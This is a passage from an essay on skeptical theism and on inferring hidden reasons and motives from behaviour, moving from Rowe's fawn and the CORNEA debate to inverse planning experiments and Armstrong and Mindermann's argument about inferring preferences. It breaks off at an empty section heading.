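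McBrayer would say that if Holt were nonetheless holding a winner, Klep's confession would have been the same, because the winner would be the Catholic ticket. But suppose Holt's wife had phoned before the confession to say that he held a winning ticket, and the line was too bad for him to hear which. He would have been nearly certain it was the Dutch one, so he would have expected Klep to confess to stealing the Catholic one. Given that Holt holds a winner, the probability of the confession he actually heard is about one in a million, so the confession easily passes the test.

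This example also shows that we should apply the test before the evidence has changed anyone's mind. McBrayer already knows about Patrick's naps when he imagines Patrick awake, so he imagines a napper having an unusual day. If he had known nothing about his son's habits, learning that Patrick was awake at three would have made him doubt that Patrick napped at all, and he would not have expected to collect months of evidence that Patrick did.

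Merlussi and Miranda find a gap in the reply, which works only if the claim about probability can be true while McBrayer's claim about the nearest possibility is false. Perrine argues that this can happen, using an urn that contains a crimson, a scarlet, a cream and a blue ball. Given that someone did not draw the crimson ball, the chance that he drew a red one is only one in three. Yet it isn't true that if he hadn't drawn the crimson ball, he would have drawn one that wasn't red, because he might have drawn the scarlet one. Merlussi and Miranda point out that this depends on a disputed theory of statements about what would have happened. On Robert Stalnaker's rival theory, the statement about what he would have drawn is neither true nor false. Merlussi and Miranda suggest keeping McBrayer's reading and allowing the evidence to differ at, or shortly after, the time when the person makes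 her claim. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to defend CORNEA in its original wording, but it matters less for a failed search, because d was already a probability.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Wykstra and Perrine also restrict CORNEA to what they call levering evidence, which is strong enough to move someone from suspended judgement, at about 50%, to belief, at about 99%. Most evidence is weaker. The emptied recycle bin, for instance, raised the observer's confidence only from 20% to 67%.

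In the restricted version of CORNEA, the evidence here is that we found no justifying reason, and the hypothesis is that there isn't one. If there is a reason, the probability of not finding it is 1 − d, so CORNEA requires that we can reasonably believe d is above 0.5. This requirement is lenient. Suppose an agnostic thinks there is a 50% chance that some good justifies the fawn's suffering, and suppose nobody ever finds a false justification. After a failed search, the probability that no such good exists is 1/(2 − d). If d is 0.6, the search meets the requirement, but this probability is only 71%. For it to reach 99%, d would have to be about 0.99.

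A search that fails the test can still be evidence. With a d of 0.4, it would take the agnostic from 50% to 63%. In 1984 Wykstra denied this for the fawn, writing that Rowe's evidence was not even weak evidence for atheism. According to a note by Wykstra and Perrine, he later described that claim as over-reaching, and he was right to withdraw it. If searchers never find false reasons, a failed search provides no evidence only when d is exactly zero, and an argument that God's reasons would often be hidden doesn't show that they all would be.

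Benton and colleagues have a different objection to the 0.5 threshold. Suppose the doctor inspects the needle and also rolls a die, which comes up three, and he treats the needle's appearance and the roll as a single piece of evidence. Even if the needle is covered in viruses, the probability of this combined evidence is at most one in six, which is below 0.5, so it passes the test. Perrine answers that CORNEA states only a necessary condition, and that the doctor's evidence fails because it is just as probable if the needle is clean. This is a fair defence of CORNEA, but it also suggests that anyone judging how much evidence a failed search provides should compare the two probabilities, as the Bayes factor does, rather than only check whether one of them is below a half.

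### From the goods we know to all goods

Rowe also argued for his conclusion without relying on how things appear. We all reason from things we have encountered to things we haven't. If someone meets a fair number of pit bulls and every one is vicious, Rowe says, she has reason to believe that all pit bulls are vicious. Likewise, if none of the goods we know of would justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering, we have reason to believe that no good would.

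How far we can trust this kind of inference depends on the sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gardener who has grown many varieties of hot pepper, differing in size, heat and origin, and has never seen one flower in early spring. She may reasonably conclude that hot peppers don't flower then. If she had grown only habaneros, she could not draw that conclusion about hot peppers in general. Alston objects that we don't know whether the goods we are aware of are a varied sample or a narrow one. We didn't pick them at random, and nobody has charted the whole range of goods to see what proportion of it we have covered.

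Bergmann turned this complaint into three claims. The first is that we have no good reason to think that the possible goods we know of are representative of the possible goods there are. The other two are the same claim about possible evils and about which goods require God to permit which evils. Bergmann leaves open whether our sample is representative, and he believes that an atheist should be able to agree with all three claims.

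Our sample has one obvious bias because it contains only goods that human beings have been able to notice. This matters if the goods that would justify the fawn's suffering are hard to notice. Suppose the team goes through a list of forty approved reasons for deleting a file and finds that none of them applies. If the company's lawyers never put confidential instructions on the list, the team would learn no more about those instructions from a list twice as long.

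Rowe came to agree that his pit bull analogy was not enough to support the inference from known goods to all goods. According to Kraay, he conceded that the premise about known goods raises the probability that no good justifies the suffering, but doesn't make it more probable than not.

Even the premise "No good we know of would justify this" may be too strong, because it implies that we have considered each known good and can tell that it would not. The novice watching the grandmaster can't tell that winning would not justify the move. Alston therefore denied that anyone was justified in believing the premise. Kraay thinks that Alston's arguments for this fail. One of them, he thinks, would mean that we could hardly ever believe that anything doesn't exist, since the bare possibility that it exists would be enough to stop us. But he agrees that Rowe should start from the more modest claim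 that we don't know of any good that would justify the suffering.

### Silence

In 1996 Rowe stopped generalising about goods and argued directly from his premise to the conclusion that God does not exist. As the last section explained, the premise is automatically true if there is no God, so how strongly it counts against God's existence depends on how probable the premise is if God exists. If that probability is 0.5, someone who starts out 50% confident that God exists should end up 33% confident. If it is 0.95, she should end up 49% confident. Assuming that God would permit the suffering only for the sake of some good, the probability of the premise if God exists is again 1 − d.

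Kraay observes that Rowe at one point relied on a figure of 0.5 without defending it. When Wykstra argued that the true figure was high, Rowe tried to show that Wykstra had given no good reason to think so. Bergmann replied that this was not enough, because anyone who argues against God's existence has to give a good reason to think the figure is not high. Rowe accepted this.

He already had a reason to offer. Suppose that God permits someone to suffer horribly for the sake of a good that she cannot understand. Rowe thinks that a loving God would then make every effort to be consciously present to her, would do his best to explain, and would give her special assurances of his love. Enormous numbers of people suffer terribly without being aware of anything of the kind. So if God exists, Rowe concludes, the goods for which he permits such suffering are more often than not goods we know of.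 This would make d fairly high, at least for human suffering. (The fawn could not follow an explanation.)

Bergmann answers that the argument assumes what it needs to prove. God might have a good reason for his silence too, and Rowe can't infer that there is none from the fact that we can't think of one, since that kind of inference is what is in dispute. Rowe agreed, and fell back on the claim that the idea of a good that would justify divine silence is implausible in itself, whatever one thinks about unknown goods. Kraay calls this a conversation-stopper. It gives theists who don't find the idea implausible nothing to consider, and if it were allowed here, an atheist could just as well have declared from the start that God is implausible in itself.

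I think Bergmann wins this exchange, but only in a limited way. Rowe could have claimed just that a loving God is less likely to stay silent than to offer comfort, rather than that nothing could justify silence. The behaviour of loving parents partly supports this weaker claim, especially since comfort doesn't depend on the sufferer understanding anything. A skeptical theist can reply that we have no idea how a God with unknown purposes would weigh comfort against everything else. But then she also has no idea how likely he would be to stay silent. That leaves d unknown rather than low, so she again faces Climenhaga's objection that an unknown probability leads to agnosticism.

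### Estimating d for any agent

The debate over the fawn suggests that when the agent is a colleague, a company or a government, we should check, among other things, how much more the agent knows about the matter than we do. A patient who can't see why a surgeon removed a healthy-looking piece of tissue learns very little from being puzzled. It is far more worrying if a second surgeon reads the notes and is puzzled too, because d depends on who is searching and how they search. Outsiders can often raise d by asking someone better qualified to look, but they can't do this when the agent is God.

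A more thorough search also raises d, but only up to a point. If 60% of the justifying reasons for deletions leave a trace in the team's shared records and the other 40% exist only in private inboxes, a ten-minute look through the records that catches half of what is there has a d of 0.3. A day's search might catch 95%, which raises d to 0.57, but searching the same records for longer can't raise it above 0.6. When people report a long search, the extra time has often done little to raise d. Philosophers have thought about the fawn for decades, but that does little to raise d if the reason lies in facts that nobody could discover by thinking.

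Rowe and Tooley both suggest that, at least normally, it is wrong to let an innocent individual suffer unless that individual stands to benefit. If this is right, we only need to look for a justification in the life of the one who suffers, rather than in the whole universe. This makes the search quite easy when a company has moved an employee to a worse job "for her own development". Kraay notes that the rule is difficult to apply to God, because the benefit might come after death. Inferring that there is no such benefit because we don't see one would be another noseeum inference.

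A record of past searches can be used to estimate d. Suppose the team knows of 20 earlier deletions that turned out to be justified, and a ten-minute conversation found the reason for six of them. Then d is about 0.3. This estimate is probably too high, because the 20 don't include deletions whose good reasons never came to light. If there were ten of those, the true figure would be six in 30, or 0.2. Nobody can count them, but we can sometimes guess whether there are many; a legal department, for example, produces more of them than a catering department.

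Finally, we can ask whether we would have heard the reason by now. Wykstra and Perrine mention a correspondent of the biblical scholar F. F. Bruce who was troubled that writers of the time, outside the New Testament, seemed to offer no proof that Jesus had lived. Bruce asked him which writers from the first fifty years after Jesus's death he would expect to provide it. Missing testimony is evidence only if we can name someone who would have known the facts, had a motive to record them, and left a record that would have reached us.

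Where there are such people, d rises over time. If half the reasons still hidden come out each week, d is 0.5 after one week and about 0.88 after three. A team that has heard nothing after three weeks should divide by eight the odds that the deletion was justified. But this works only for reasons that somebody would have passed on. If the colleague deleted the file to protect a person who had complained in confidence, the people who know are the least likely to mention it, and the team should expect to hear nothing in three weeks.

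## What else becomes doubtful if reasons may always be hidden

If the team's colleague may have deleted the file for a reason nobody will ever discover, she could presumably also lie to them for such a reason, and she may have had a hidden purpose when she helped them last month. Critics of skeptical theism raise the same difficulty about God. They argue that if hidden reasons could justify God in permitting the fawn's suffering, we can no longer be sure whether God tells us the truth, what we ought to do, or whether any evidence supports God's existence.

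### Whether God might be deceiving us

Jonbäck reports Bruce Russell's argument that God might deceive us for a greater good, and that skeptical theists can't deny this without giving up their own position. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, God makes us believe that the earth is extremely old when it is young. Atheists can dismiss this because it requires God to exist. Other theists can say that they see no reason that would justify such a deception, so there probably isn't one. Skeptical theists can't say this, because it is a noseeum inference, and they hold that we shouldn't rely on those where God is concerned.

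Descartes thought that a perfect being could not deceive anyone, because all deception comes from some defect. Maitzen, in *The Moral Skepticism Objection to Skeptical Theism*, answers that the defect may lie in the situation rather than in the deceiver. Someone who lies to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding is responding well to a bad situation. If lying is sometimes the best thing to do, God's perfection alone doesn't rule out divine deception. We would also have to claim that God has no good reason to deceive us.

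Michael Bergmann replies that we can know about the world without first ruling out deception. Some philosophers hold that a person can know something without being able to say what makes it knowledge. On this view, someone with good eyesight who sees a tree knows it is there, and can then conclude that God is not deceiving her about it.

Boyce, in *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, points out that people who accept CORNEA can't reply in quite this way, because they need grounds for trusting an experience that don't depend on the experience itself. He imagines being told before surgery that he has about a 50% chance of losing both hands after an accident. The accident has also destroyed most of his memories, so he can't appeal to years of seeing accurately. He wakes up, looks down and seems to see his hands. Under CORNEA, this is good evidence that he still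 has them only if he can reasonably believe that he would probably not seem to see hands if he had none. A skeptical theist can't defend that belief by saying that God would have no reason to create the illusion.

Boyce's solution is that, unless we have some reason to think otherwise, we may assume things are very probably as they vividly appear. Suppose this entitles the patient to think it 99.9% likely that he has hands, given that he seems to see them. He started at 50%, so the two figures are consistent only if the chance that he would seem to see hands if he had none is at most about one in a thousand. He can therefore infer that God is unlikely to be deceiving him, without claiming to know anything about God's reasons.

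This is a good reply, since almost everyone needs some default of this kind. A skeptical theist admits that she can't rule out deception by thinking about God's purposes, but admitting this doesn't give her a reason to expect deception.

The reply is weaker for things people could know only because God has told them. Many religious traditions hold that an eternal, blissful afterlife is one of these. Philosophers including Erik Wielenberg and Hud Hudson have argued that skeptical theists can't reasonably believe God's promise of one. Nobody can check for an afterlife the way a patient who doubts his eyes can touch his hands or ask a nurse.

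A skeptical theist could extend the default to testimony, since we normally believe what people tell us. But we believe a stranger about the time of the next train partly because we can't think why he would lie. She can't rely on this in God's case, because she holds that God may have reasons we can't think of. The default also no longer applies when there is positive evidence of deception, and Maitzen notes that Wielenberg cites passages in both the Old and New Testaments that portray God as deceiving people. Believers who accept those passages have a reason for doubt that the patient lacks.

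### Whether we should step in

Someone who sees a man beating a child and could easily stop him would normally reason in four steps: she has a reason to step in, she has found no reason not to, so there is no reason not to, and therefore she ought to step in. Almeida and Oppy, in *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil*, point out that the third step is a noseeum inference, which concludes that something doesn't exist because we haven't found it. If our ignorance of what is valuable prevents us from inferring that nothing justifies God in permitting the beating, it should also prevent her from inferring that nothing would justify her in permitting it. She could still say that the beating is terrible and that she has some duty to stop it, but she couldn't conclude that, all things considered, she should.

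They compare her with someone deciding whether to have Weetbix for breakfast. His choice might determine the next election through a chain of causes nobody could trace. He sensibly ignores this possibility because he gives it a negligible probability. If he refused to assign it a probability, he could still choose a breakfast, but he might as well toss a coin.

Skeptical theists reply that everyone is in this position. No one knows all the consequences of their actions, and Almeida and Oppy themselves remark that many good deeds must have been causally necessary for Hitler to be born. We still act on the reasons we know about. There is a good case for doing so when the unknown consequences are as likely to favour one choice as the other. If the beating would do 100 units of harm, and the unknown effects of stepping in average zero, a bystander should step in.

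This requires her to compare the unknown effects of her two options, but not to know how large they are. Climenhaga gives a similar example in *If We Can't Tell What Theism Predicts*. He may have no idea how likely he was to tie his left shoe first this morning, but he can still see that God's existence makes it neither more nor less likely. The charge of paralysis therefore succeeds only against skeptical theists who say that we can't even make comparisons. Some seem to say this about the probability of evil, and they have no obvious reason to be more confident about the effects of a rescue.

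Theists have a further problem. They don't think the unknowns balance, because they believe that God has a justification for whatever suffering he permits. The bystander could therefore reason that if neither she nor God stops the beating, it must have been justified.

Stephen Wykstra distinguished two cases in 1984. An evil may itself be necessary for some good, or the good may require only that God doesn't prevent the evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mother who could force her daughter to do her homework but lets the girl decide, knowing that she may get an embarrassingly low mark. The mark itself does no good, but the mother allows it because having the choice may make her daughter more responsible. If God permits the beating because he wants people to be responsible for one another, the bystander loses nothing of value by stopping it, since she is doing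 what the permission was meant to make possible.

This shows that God could be justified in permitting the beating even though she would not be, but not that God's reasons are usually of this kind. A skeptical theist has little basis for saying how often they are. The distinction is also less useful in the fawn's case, since nobody was there to rescue it.

Another reply, from Bergmann, is that goods we don't know about create no duties for us. An all-knowing God might then have a duty to permit the beating while the bystander has a duty to stop it. Almeida and Oppy object that unknown goods could still permit her to hold back, because people can have rights they are unaware of. That is true, but it matters less than they suggest. A man who takes a coat from a restaurant without realising it is his own has every right to take it, but we would still think badly of him. If we judge the bystander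 by what she knew, an unknown right to stand aside is no defence.

Maitzen argues for the more modest conclusion that a bystander would be permitted, but not obliged, to rescue a child. He imagines a tribesman who walks into a jungle hospital and sees a stranger about to cut open his wife. The tribesman has heard of strangely dressed people who miraculously save the dying by cutting them open, and he believes he wouldn't recognise such a miracle if he saw one. Maitzen thinks the tribesman is permitted to attack the surgeon but has no obligation to. If we are as ignorant about value as the tribesman is about medicine, we have no obligation to rescue the child either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers, including Sharon Street, have argued that skeptical theism undermines our knowledge of what we ought to do all things considered.

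The comparison is unfair to the skeptical theist in one respect. The tribesman has heard of people who heal by cutting, so he has a specific reason to think this apparent attack may be help, whereas the bystander has never heard of a beating that saved a child's life. Maitzen's argument is stronger when he turns to another belief many theists hold, that God can always make suffering turn out for the sufferer's best. Parents allow painful rabies injections because they expect their children to benefit. Someone who expected the same of every injury would have less reason to prevent injuries. But this difficulty comes more from confidence in God's goodness than from ignorance of his reasons.

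Bergmann and Michael Rea point out that skeptical theists, being theists, typically believe God has commanded them to prevent harm, and that they can obey a command without understanding it. Maitzen answers that they still have to recognise the command as God's. If a man announced that God had told him to give up gambling and donate the money to charity, his fellow churchgoers would probably be pleased. If he announced that God had told him to slaughter everyone in the next town, they would say that God could not have done so, mainly because the act was wicked. Believers make similar judgements about scripture. Maitzen doubts, for example, that Bergmann and Rea follow the rule in Leviticus against wearing linen and wool together.

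Panchuk's *Has God indeed said?* raises the same problem about much worse commands. Many Christians deny that God ever endorsed slavery or the slaughter of the Canaanites, often because such commands would be so evil. They can't rely on that argument if they have no idea what God might have reason to command. Appealing to commands also brings back the problem of deception. Seigal's *Skeptical Theism, Moral Skepticism, and Divine Deception* (2010) argues that the replies he considers to the charge of moral scepticism leave skeptical theists with no grounds for ruling out even maximal deception by God.

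### Whether we could tell that God exists

A numerical example illustrates Climenhaga's argument for agnosticism. Suppose that, before we consider evil, God's existence is 90% probable, so the odds are nine to one in its favour. Suppose also that the evil we observe has a probability of one in ten if there is no God and one in a thousand if there is. That evil is then a hundred times less probable with God than without him. The odds fall to nine to a hundred, which makes God's existence about 8% probable.

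A skeptical theist may object that we have no idea whether the chance that God would permit this evil is one in a thousand. But then she can say only that the probability that God exists is somewhere between zero, if he certainly would not permit it, and about 99%, if he certainly would.

Further evidence wouldn't let her conclude that God probably exists. Suppose we discover something a million times more probable if God exists than if he doesn't. The odds would still be about 11,000 to one against his existence if the probability of evil given God were one in a trillion, which she has said she can't rule out. Climenhaga imagines someone who prays for a sign and sees the stars rearrange themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed. Surely that would make God's existence probable for her. But if the probability of evil given God is completely unknown, she couldn't say so, because her evidence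 would still include all the evil in the world.

One might object that we can sometimes know a probability without knowing the numbers that produce it. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is the chance that it lands heads and then gives exactly 53 heads in the next hundred tosses, plus the chance that it lands heads and doesn't. Most people know neither of these, but they know the total is a half. Climenhaga replies that they can see this directly from the coin, whereas God's existence is supposed to help explain the world we observe, so we have to work backwards from the evidence to its explanation. This is like working out which of two urns, chosen by a coin toss, a ball was drawn from. If the first urn has two white balls and a black one, and the second has one of each, a white ball has a 4/7 chance of having come from the first. Someone who had no idea how many white balls were in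 the first urn could not work this out.

Another response is that the probability that God would permit evils like ours does not exist, so we cannot be ignorant of it. Mark Murphy holds this because he thinks God has complete discretion over whether to permit them. Climenhaga answers that God's existence would then have no probability on our evidence either, so Murphy's view does not make it easier to believe in God.

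Even if we can't tell whether God's existence is probable, concluding that we shouldn't believe in God takes a further step. Climenhaga thinks that a rational belief has to respond to the strength of the evidence, not merely happen to agree with it. Somebody who becomes a theist because a coin landed heads isn't rational, even if the evidence favours theism. He admits that this step is more open to dispute than the mathematics. A theist might reply that we may believe anything that could, for all we can tell, be probable on our evidence, but atheists could then use the same rule to ignore every argument for God. Similar reasoning might also let us believe that a meteorite will wipe out most of humanity tomorrow, since we would have no idea how likely God is to permit that.

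Simek, who builds on Climenhaga's argument in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, explains why not knowing the probability of single evils would also leave us not knowing the probability of all the world's evils together. That probability is the probability of the first evil, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so we can't calculate it if we know none of these numbers.

There might be another way to estimate the total, using evidence that doesn't come from its parts. An author can believe every claim in her book and still expect the book to contain a mistake, because her previous books did. Simek replies that skeptical theists would need similar evidence about evil, and that to get it they would have to explain why God might create a world with this much evil. Their doubts about our grasp of God's reasons make it hard for them to explain this with any confidence.

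He thinks they would do better to separate the question of whether an evil serves some greater good from the question of how likely God would be to permit it. We may be able to answer the second without being able to answer the first. We might even conclude that God was certain to permit an evil, as one Christian tradition holds about the crucifixion. But once skeptical theists allow such estimates, they can no longer use our ignorance to dismiss every argument from a particular evil.

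Climenhaga suggests that they could make the weaker claim that our ignorance of God's reasons should raise our estimate of how probable evil is if God exists. If it raised the estimate from one in a thousand to one in fifty, for instance, the probability that God exists would be 64% instead of 8%. Evil would still be evidence against God, since that probability was 90% before, but much weaker evidence.

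### Excuses that cover every act

The same difficulty arises for any agent whose friends excuse whatever she does. Suppose a friend of the colleague insists that nothing she does with a file should count against her, because a good colleague might have done the same for a reason nobody can see. Suppose also that when bad colleagues find an old file, they delete it 50% of the time, leave it alone 40% of the time and move it to a labelled folder 10% of the time. If none of these acts counts against her, good colleagues must be at least as likely as bad ones to do each of them. Since the percentages for good colleagues must also add up to 100, they must be exactly 50, 40 and 10. Moving the file to a labelled folder is then no evidence that she is good.

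If no possible act would count against an agent, then no act can count in her favour either, whatever the probabilities are. This includes the act of assuring someone that she had a good reason. If her friend's excuse, that she may have hidden reasons, also covers that act, then her assurance is no evidence that she is good.

Skeptical theists who say the probabilities are unknown rather than equal get a similar result. If we have no idea how likely God is to let a sick child die, we have no idea how likely he is to let her recover either. Maitzen mentions the familiar objection that if our grasp of value is too poor for us to count suffering as evidence against God's goodness, it is also too poor for us to count sudden cures and averted disasters as evidence for it.

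A more limited excuse doesn't have this effect. The friend might say only that good colleagues sometimes delete files for confidential reasons, so they delete an old file 20% of the time, leave it alone 50% of the time and move it 30% of the time. Deleting the file then counts against her by a factor of 2.5, and moving it counts in her favour by a factor of 3. The team might have almost no chance of discovering a confidential reason, but it could still learn something about her from what she does. So a skeptical theist can consistently say that d is very low without saying that we can learn nothing about God from his acts.

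The friend could keep the broader excuse if he had another reason to trust her. Perhaps the company's lawyer has read the confidential instructions behind her deletions and vouches for her. The team doesn't need to see the instructions, but it needs a reason to trust the lawyer that isn't open to the same doubt. Almeida and Oppy allow that a theist may have similar independent grounds for believing in God, and may infer from them that unknown goods justify the evil we see. But Climenhaga points out that if the theist has such grounds, they are her answer to the argument from evil, and she gains nothing by adding that the probability of evil is unknown.

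## Inferring motives from behaviour, and why several motives fit

If nobody can vouch for the colleague, the team has to infer her motive from what she did. To do that, they need an explanation of why someone with a bad motive would delete a file instead of, say, moving it. The earlier model has no such explanation, only an assumption that bad colleagues delete a file half the time when nothing justifies it.

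### From the act back to the motive

People plan by starting from what they want and believe and working out what to do. In inverse planning, an observer works backwards from an act to the goals and beliefs that would have led a roughly rational agent to it. He first lists the combinations of goal and belief that might explain the act. For each one, he works out how probable the act would be if the agent had that goal and belief, and multiplies this by the combination's prior probability. He then divides each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

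"Roughly rational" means that people usually choose the option that best serves their goals. In a common formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βU), where U is the option's value to the agent and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. She chooses at random when β is zero and almost always chooses the best option when β is very large.

Suppose β is about 1.1, so that each extra point of value makes an option three times as likely. The colleague could delete the file, move it to an archive folder or leave it alone. The team thinks of three explanations, and the numbers are again invented:

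- **Malice.** She wants the team to lose the figures. Deleting the file is worth 3 points to her, moving it 1 and leaving it 0. The odds are 27 to 3 to 1, so she deletes it 87% of the time.
- **Mistake.** She wants a tidy drive and wrongly believes that nobody uses the file. Deleting it is worth 2 points, moving it 1 and leaving it 0, so she deletes it 69% of the time.
- **Hidden information.** She has learned that the file contains customers' home addresses and has to go. Deleting it is worth 3 points and the other options nothing, so she deletes it 93% of the time.

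| Explanation | Prior | Chance of deletion | Prior × chance | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malice | 5% | 87% | 0.044 | 6% |
| Mistake | 65% | 69% | 0.450 | 58% |
| Hidden information | 30% | 93% | 0.279 | 36% |

The deletion has hardly changed the probabilities. It was much stronger evidence in the earlier model, because most good colleagues had no reason to touch the file. This list includes only people who had a reason, real or imagined. Observers tend to make lists like this because they start by asking why anyone would have done it. Every explanation they think of makes the act fairly likely, so their conclusion depends mostly on their priors. If the true explanation isn't on the list, the calculation divides its probability among the others, and nothing in the result shows that it is missing.

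### How well this describes people

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether people reason this way. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, and described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked places. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the alien's goal. The experimenters varied the alien's path, the position of one goal, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

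When the alien walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, participants thought it less likely to be heading for the goal that the gap led to. In some animations the alien's last few steps fitted two goals equally well, but participants still thought one nearly twice as likely as the other because the alien had earlier ignored a shortcut to the other. They were considering what it would have done if it had wanted something else.

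The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of several models. The best was an inverse planning model that allowed the alien to change its goal, with a correlation of 0.97. A simple rule that the alien wants whatever it last moved towards reached 0.96, because the two models made similar predictions for most animations. The rule did worst on the paths where earlier steps mattered. In a second experiment, also with 16 participants, people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had wanted at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model, 0.91 for the simple rule and 0.57 for a model with one fixed goal.

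In the third experiment, 23 participants saw complete paths and predicted which way the same alien would go from a new starting point. The model that best matched their answers, with a correlation of 0.96, allowed for a stop along the way. Baker and colleagues point out that enough imaginary stops could explain any path. Their model therefore gives complicated goals a lower prior, so a complicated goal comes out as more probable only when it explains the path much better than a simple one does. Someone who passes a street corner slightly off her route home from work probably just wants to get home. If she also goes far out of her way to pass that corner on her way home from the doctor's, she probably wants something there.

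These correlations show that the model predicts people's judgements, at least for small groups from one university's pool of volunteers, but not that the judgements are right. The maze also left out most of what makes the deleted file hard to explain. Participants knew that the alien was pursuing a goal, and the model assumed that the alien knew where everything was, so the alien couldn't make the colleague's kind of mistake, which depends on a false belief. Baker and colleagues sketch a fuller model in which beliefs depend on what the agent has been able to see, but they didn't test it in these experiments.

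Malice also requires a goal that concerns somebody else. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to such goals. Its model infers from one agent's movements whether it is helping or hindering another agent, for example one trying to climb a hill.

### What an agent will put up with

Effort is often better evidence of a motive than the act itself. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that people assume from a very young age that others choose the option whose reward most exceeds the effort and other drawbacks involved. On this assumption, someone who accepts large drawbacks must expect a reward that outweighs them.

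In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, then choose cookies when the cookies were closer. The children said the puppet preferred crackers, although it had chosen each snack once, so they had allowed for the distance. In another, two puppets took cookies from a low box instead of crackers from a high one. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and the other had no preference. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, they picked the one that preferred crackers, even though neither had tried to climb.

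When two-year-olds judge character, they also consider how hard it would have been to help. They watched one puppet make a toy play music on the first attempt and another take several. Both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy. The children judged the less competent puppet to be nicer, presumably because helping would have been harder for it. The team could likewise judge the colleague's failure to warn anyone more harshly if she spent the afternoon chatting to them than if she had to run for a train.

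Suppose deleting the file had been two points less attractive to her, perhaps because she had to find an administrator's password. Someone who only wanted a tidy drive would then delete it 20% of the time instead of 69%. The probability of a mistake falls from 58% to 39%, and the probability of hidden information rises from 36% to 54%. But malice stays at about 6%, because a malicious colleague and a protective one might both think the trouble worthwhile. The trouble she accepts is evidence of how much she wanted something, but not of whether she wanted something good.

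The effort someone puts into an act indicates what the result was worth to her only if she knew in advance how much effort it would take. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe four-year-olds who saw two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then heard one of the puppets say "yuck". The children correctly inferred that this puppet had never seen the fruits before. Similarly, if a colleague expects a deletion to take ten seconds and is still struggling with it an hour later, she has not shown that it was worth an hour to her when she began.

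The agent may also enjoy an action that looks burdensome. People who take a long walk to a café may want the coffee badly, or they may like walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues think observers assume by default that actions are burdensome and outcomes rewarding, and consider other explanations when that assumption doesn't fit. They stress that their theory is about how people think others decide, and that utility theory often predicts real economic choices badly.

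### When wants and errors can't be told apart

Computer scientists have studied the same problem under the name inverse reinforcement learning. They represent what an agent wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each act in each situation, and try to infer this function from the agent's behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) trace the difficulty of doing this to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who showed in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

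Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If we double every reward, the agent still ranks her options the same way. Other ambiguity is more troublesome. Someone who always drives to work along the coast may like the sea or dislike the motorway. If she is perfectly rational, we can in principle find out which by watching her in enough different situations, such as a town with a motorway and no sea. But people aren't perfectly rational, and we don't know exactly how they fall short, which creates a further ambiguity that more watching may never remove.

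Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into her reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which turns her wants into behaviour and includes all her skills, biases and confusions. An observer can see neither. At best he can learn her policy, which is what she would do in every possible situation. Any pair of R and p that produces this policy fits everything he could ever observe.

They then construct a fully rational agent by choosing its rewards to fit the policy. In each situation, it gets a reward of 1 for doing what the real person does and 0 for anything else. Its planner always picks the act with the highest reward, so it behaves exactly as she does. Next they reverse both the rewards and the planner to make an anti-rational agent. It gets −1 for doing what she does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the act with the lowest reward, so it also behaves exactly as she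 does. A third agent wants nothing, and its planner just produces her behaviour.

The rational version of the colleague deleted the file because she wanted it gone. The anti-rational version wanted to keep it, but deleted it because she always does the opposite of what would get her what she wants. No further observation can distinguish them, since they would act alike in every situation. The same is true for any planner and reward function, however realistic, because reversing both what an agent wants and how she pursues it leaves her behaviour unchanged.

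The anti-rational colleague is hardly more complicated than the realistic one on a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Adding a couple of minus signs to a program for the realistic colleague turns it into a program for the anti-rational one. So we can't dismiss her as absurdly complicated, or use simplicity to decide whether she wants something or wants to avoid it.

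Choosing the simplest explanation may even favour the wrong one. A program that describes a person's wants and faults also determines her behaviour, so it can hardly be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The three artificial agents need only a few lines beyond such a description, so they are about as simple as possible. A realistic account would need much more detail, such as how far an irrelevant number can affect what someone will pay, and why it affects the price of chocolate more than that of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this second argument only as a conjecture. Their first argument doesn't depend on it, though both assume a programming language that can express simple operations briefly.

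Nobody on the team will seriously wonder whether the colleague wants the opposite of everything she pursues. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong. This seems right, and it means that two observers may agree about everything an agent has done and still disagree about the motive.

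Another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples is less extreme. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. These goals are opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense for either one, given the belief that goes with it.

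Inverse planning avoids the anti-rational agent by assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones. But the usual formula also treats their errors as random, and many errors aren't. Under this formula, someone who forgets to claim her expenses every month will look as if she doesn't want the money. Researchers can allow for known biases such as impatience and estimate them together with the person's wants. Armstrong and Mindermann think it is also promising to start by assuming random errors and then adjust the planner to fit systematic ones. Both approaches still need some assumption about which errors are plausible.

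### Breaking the tie

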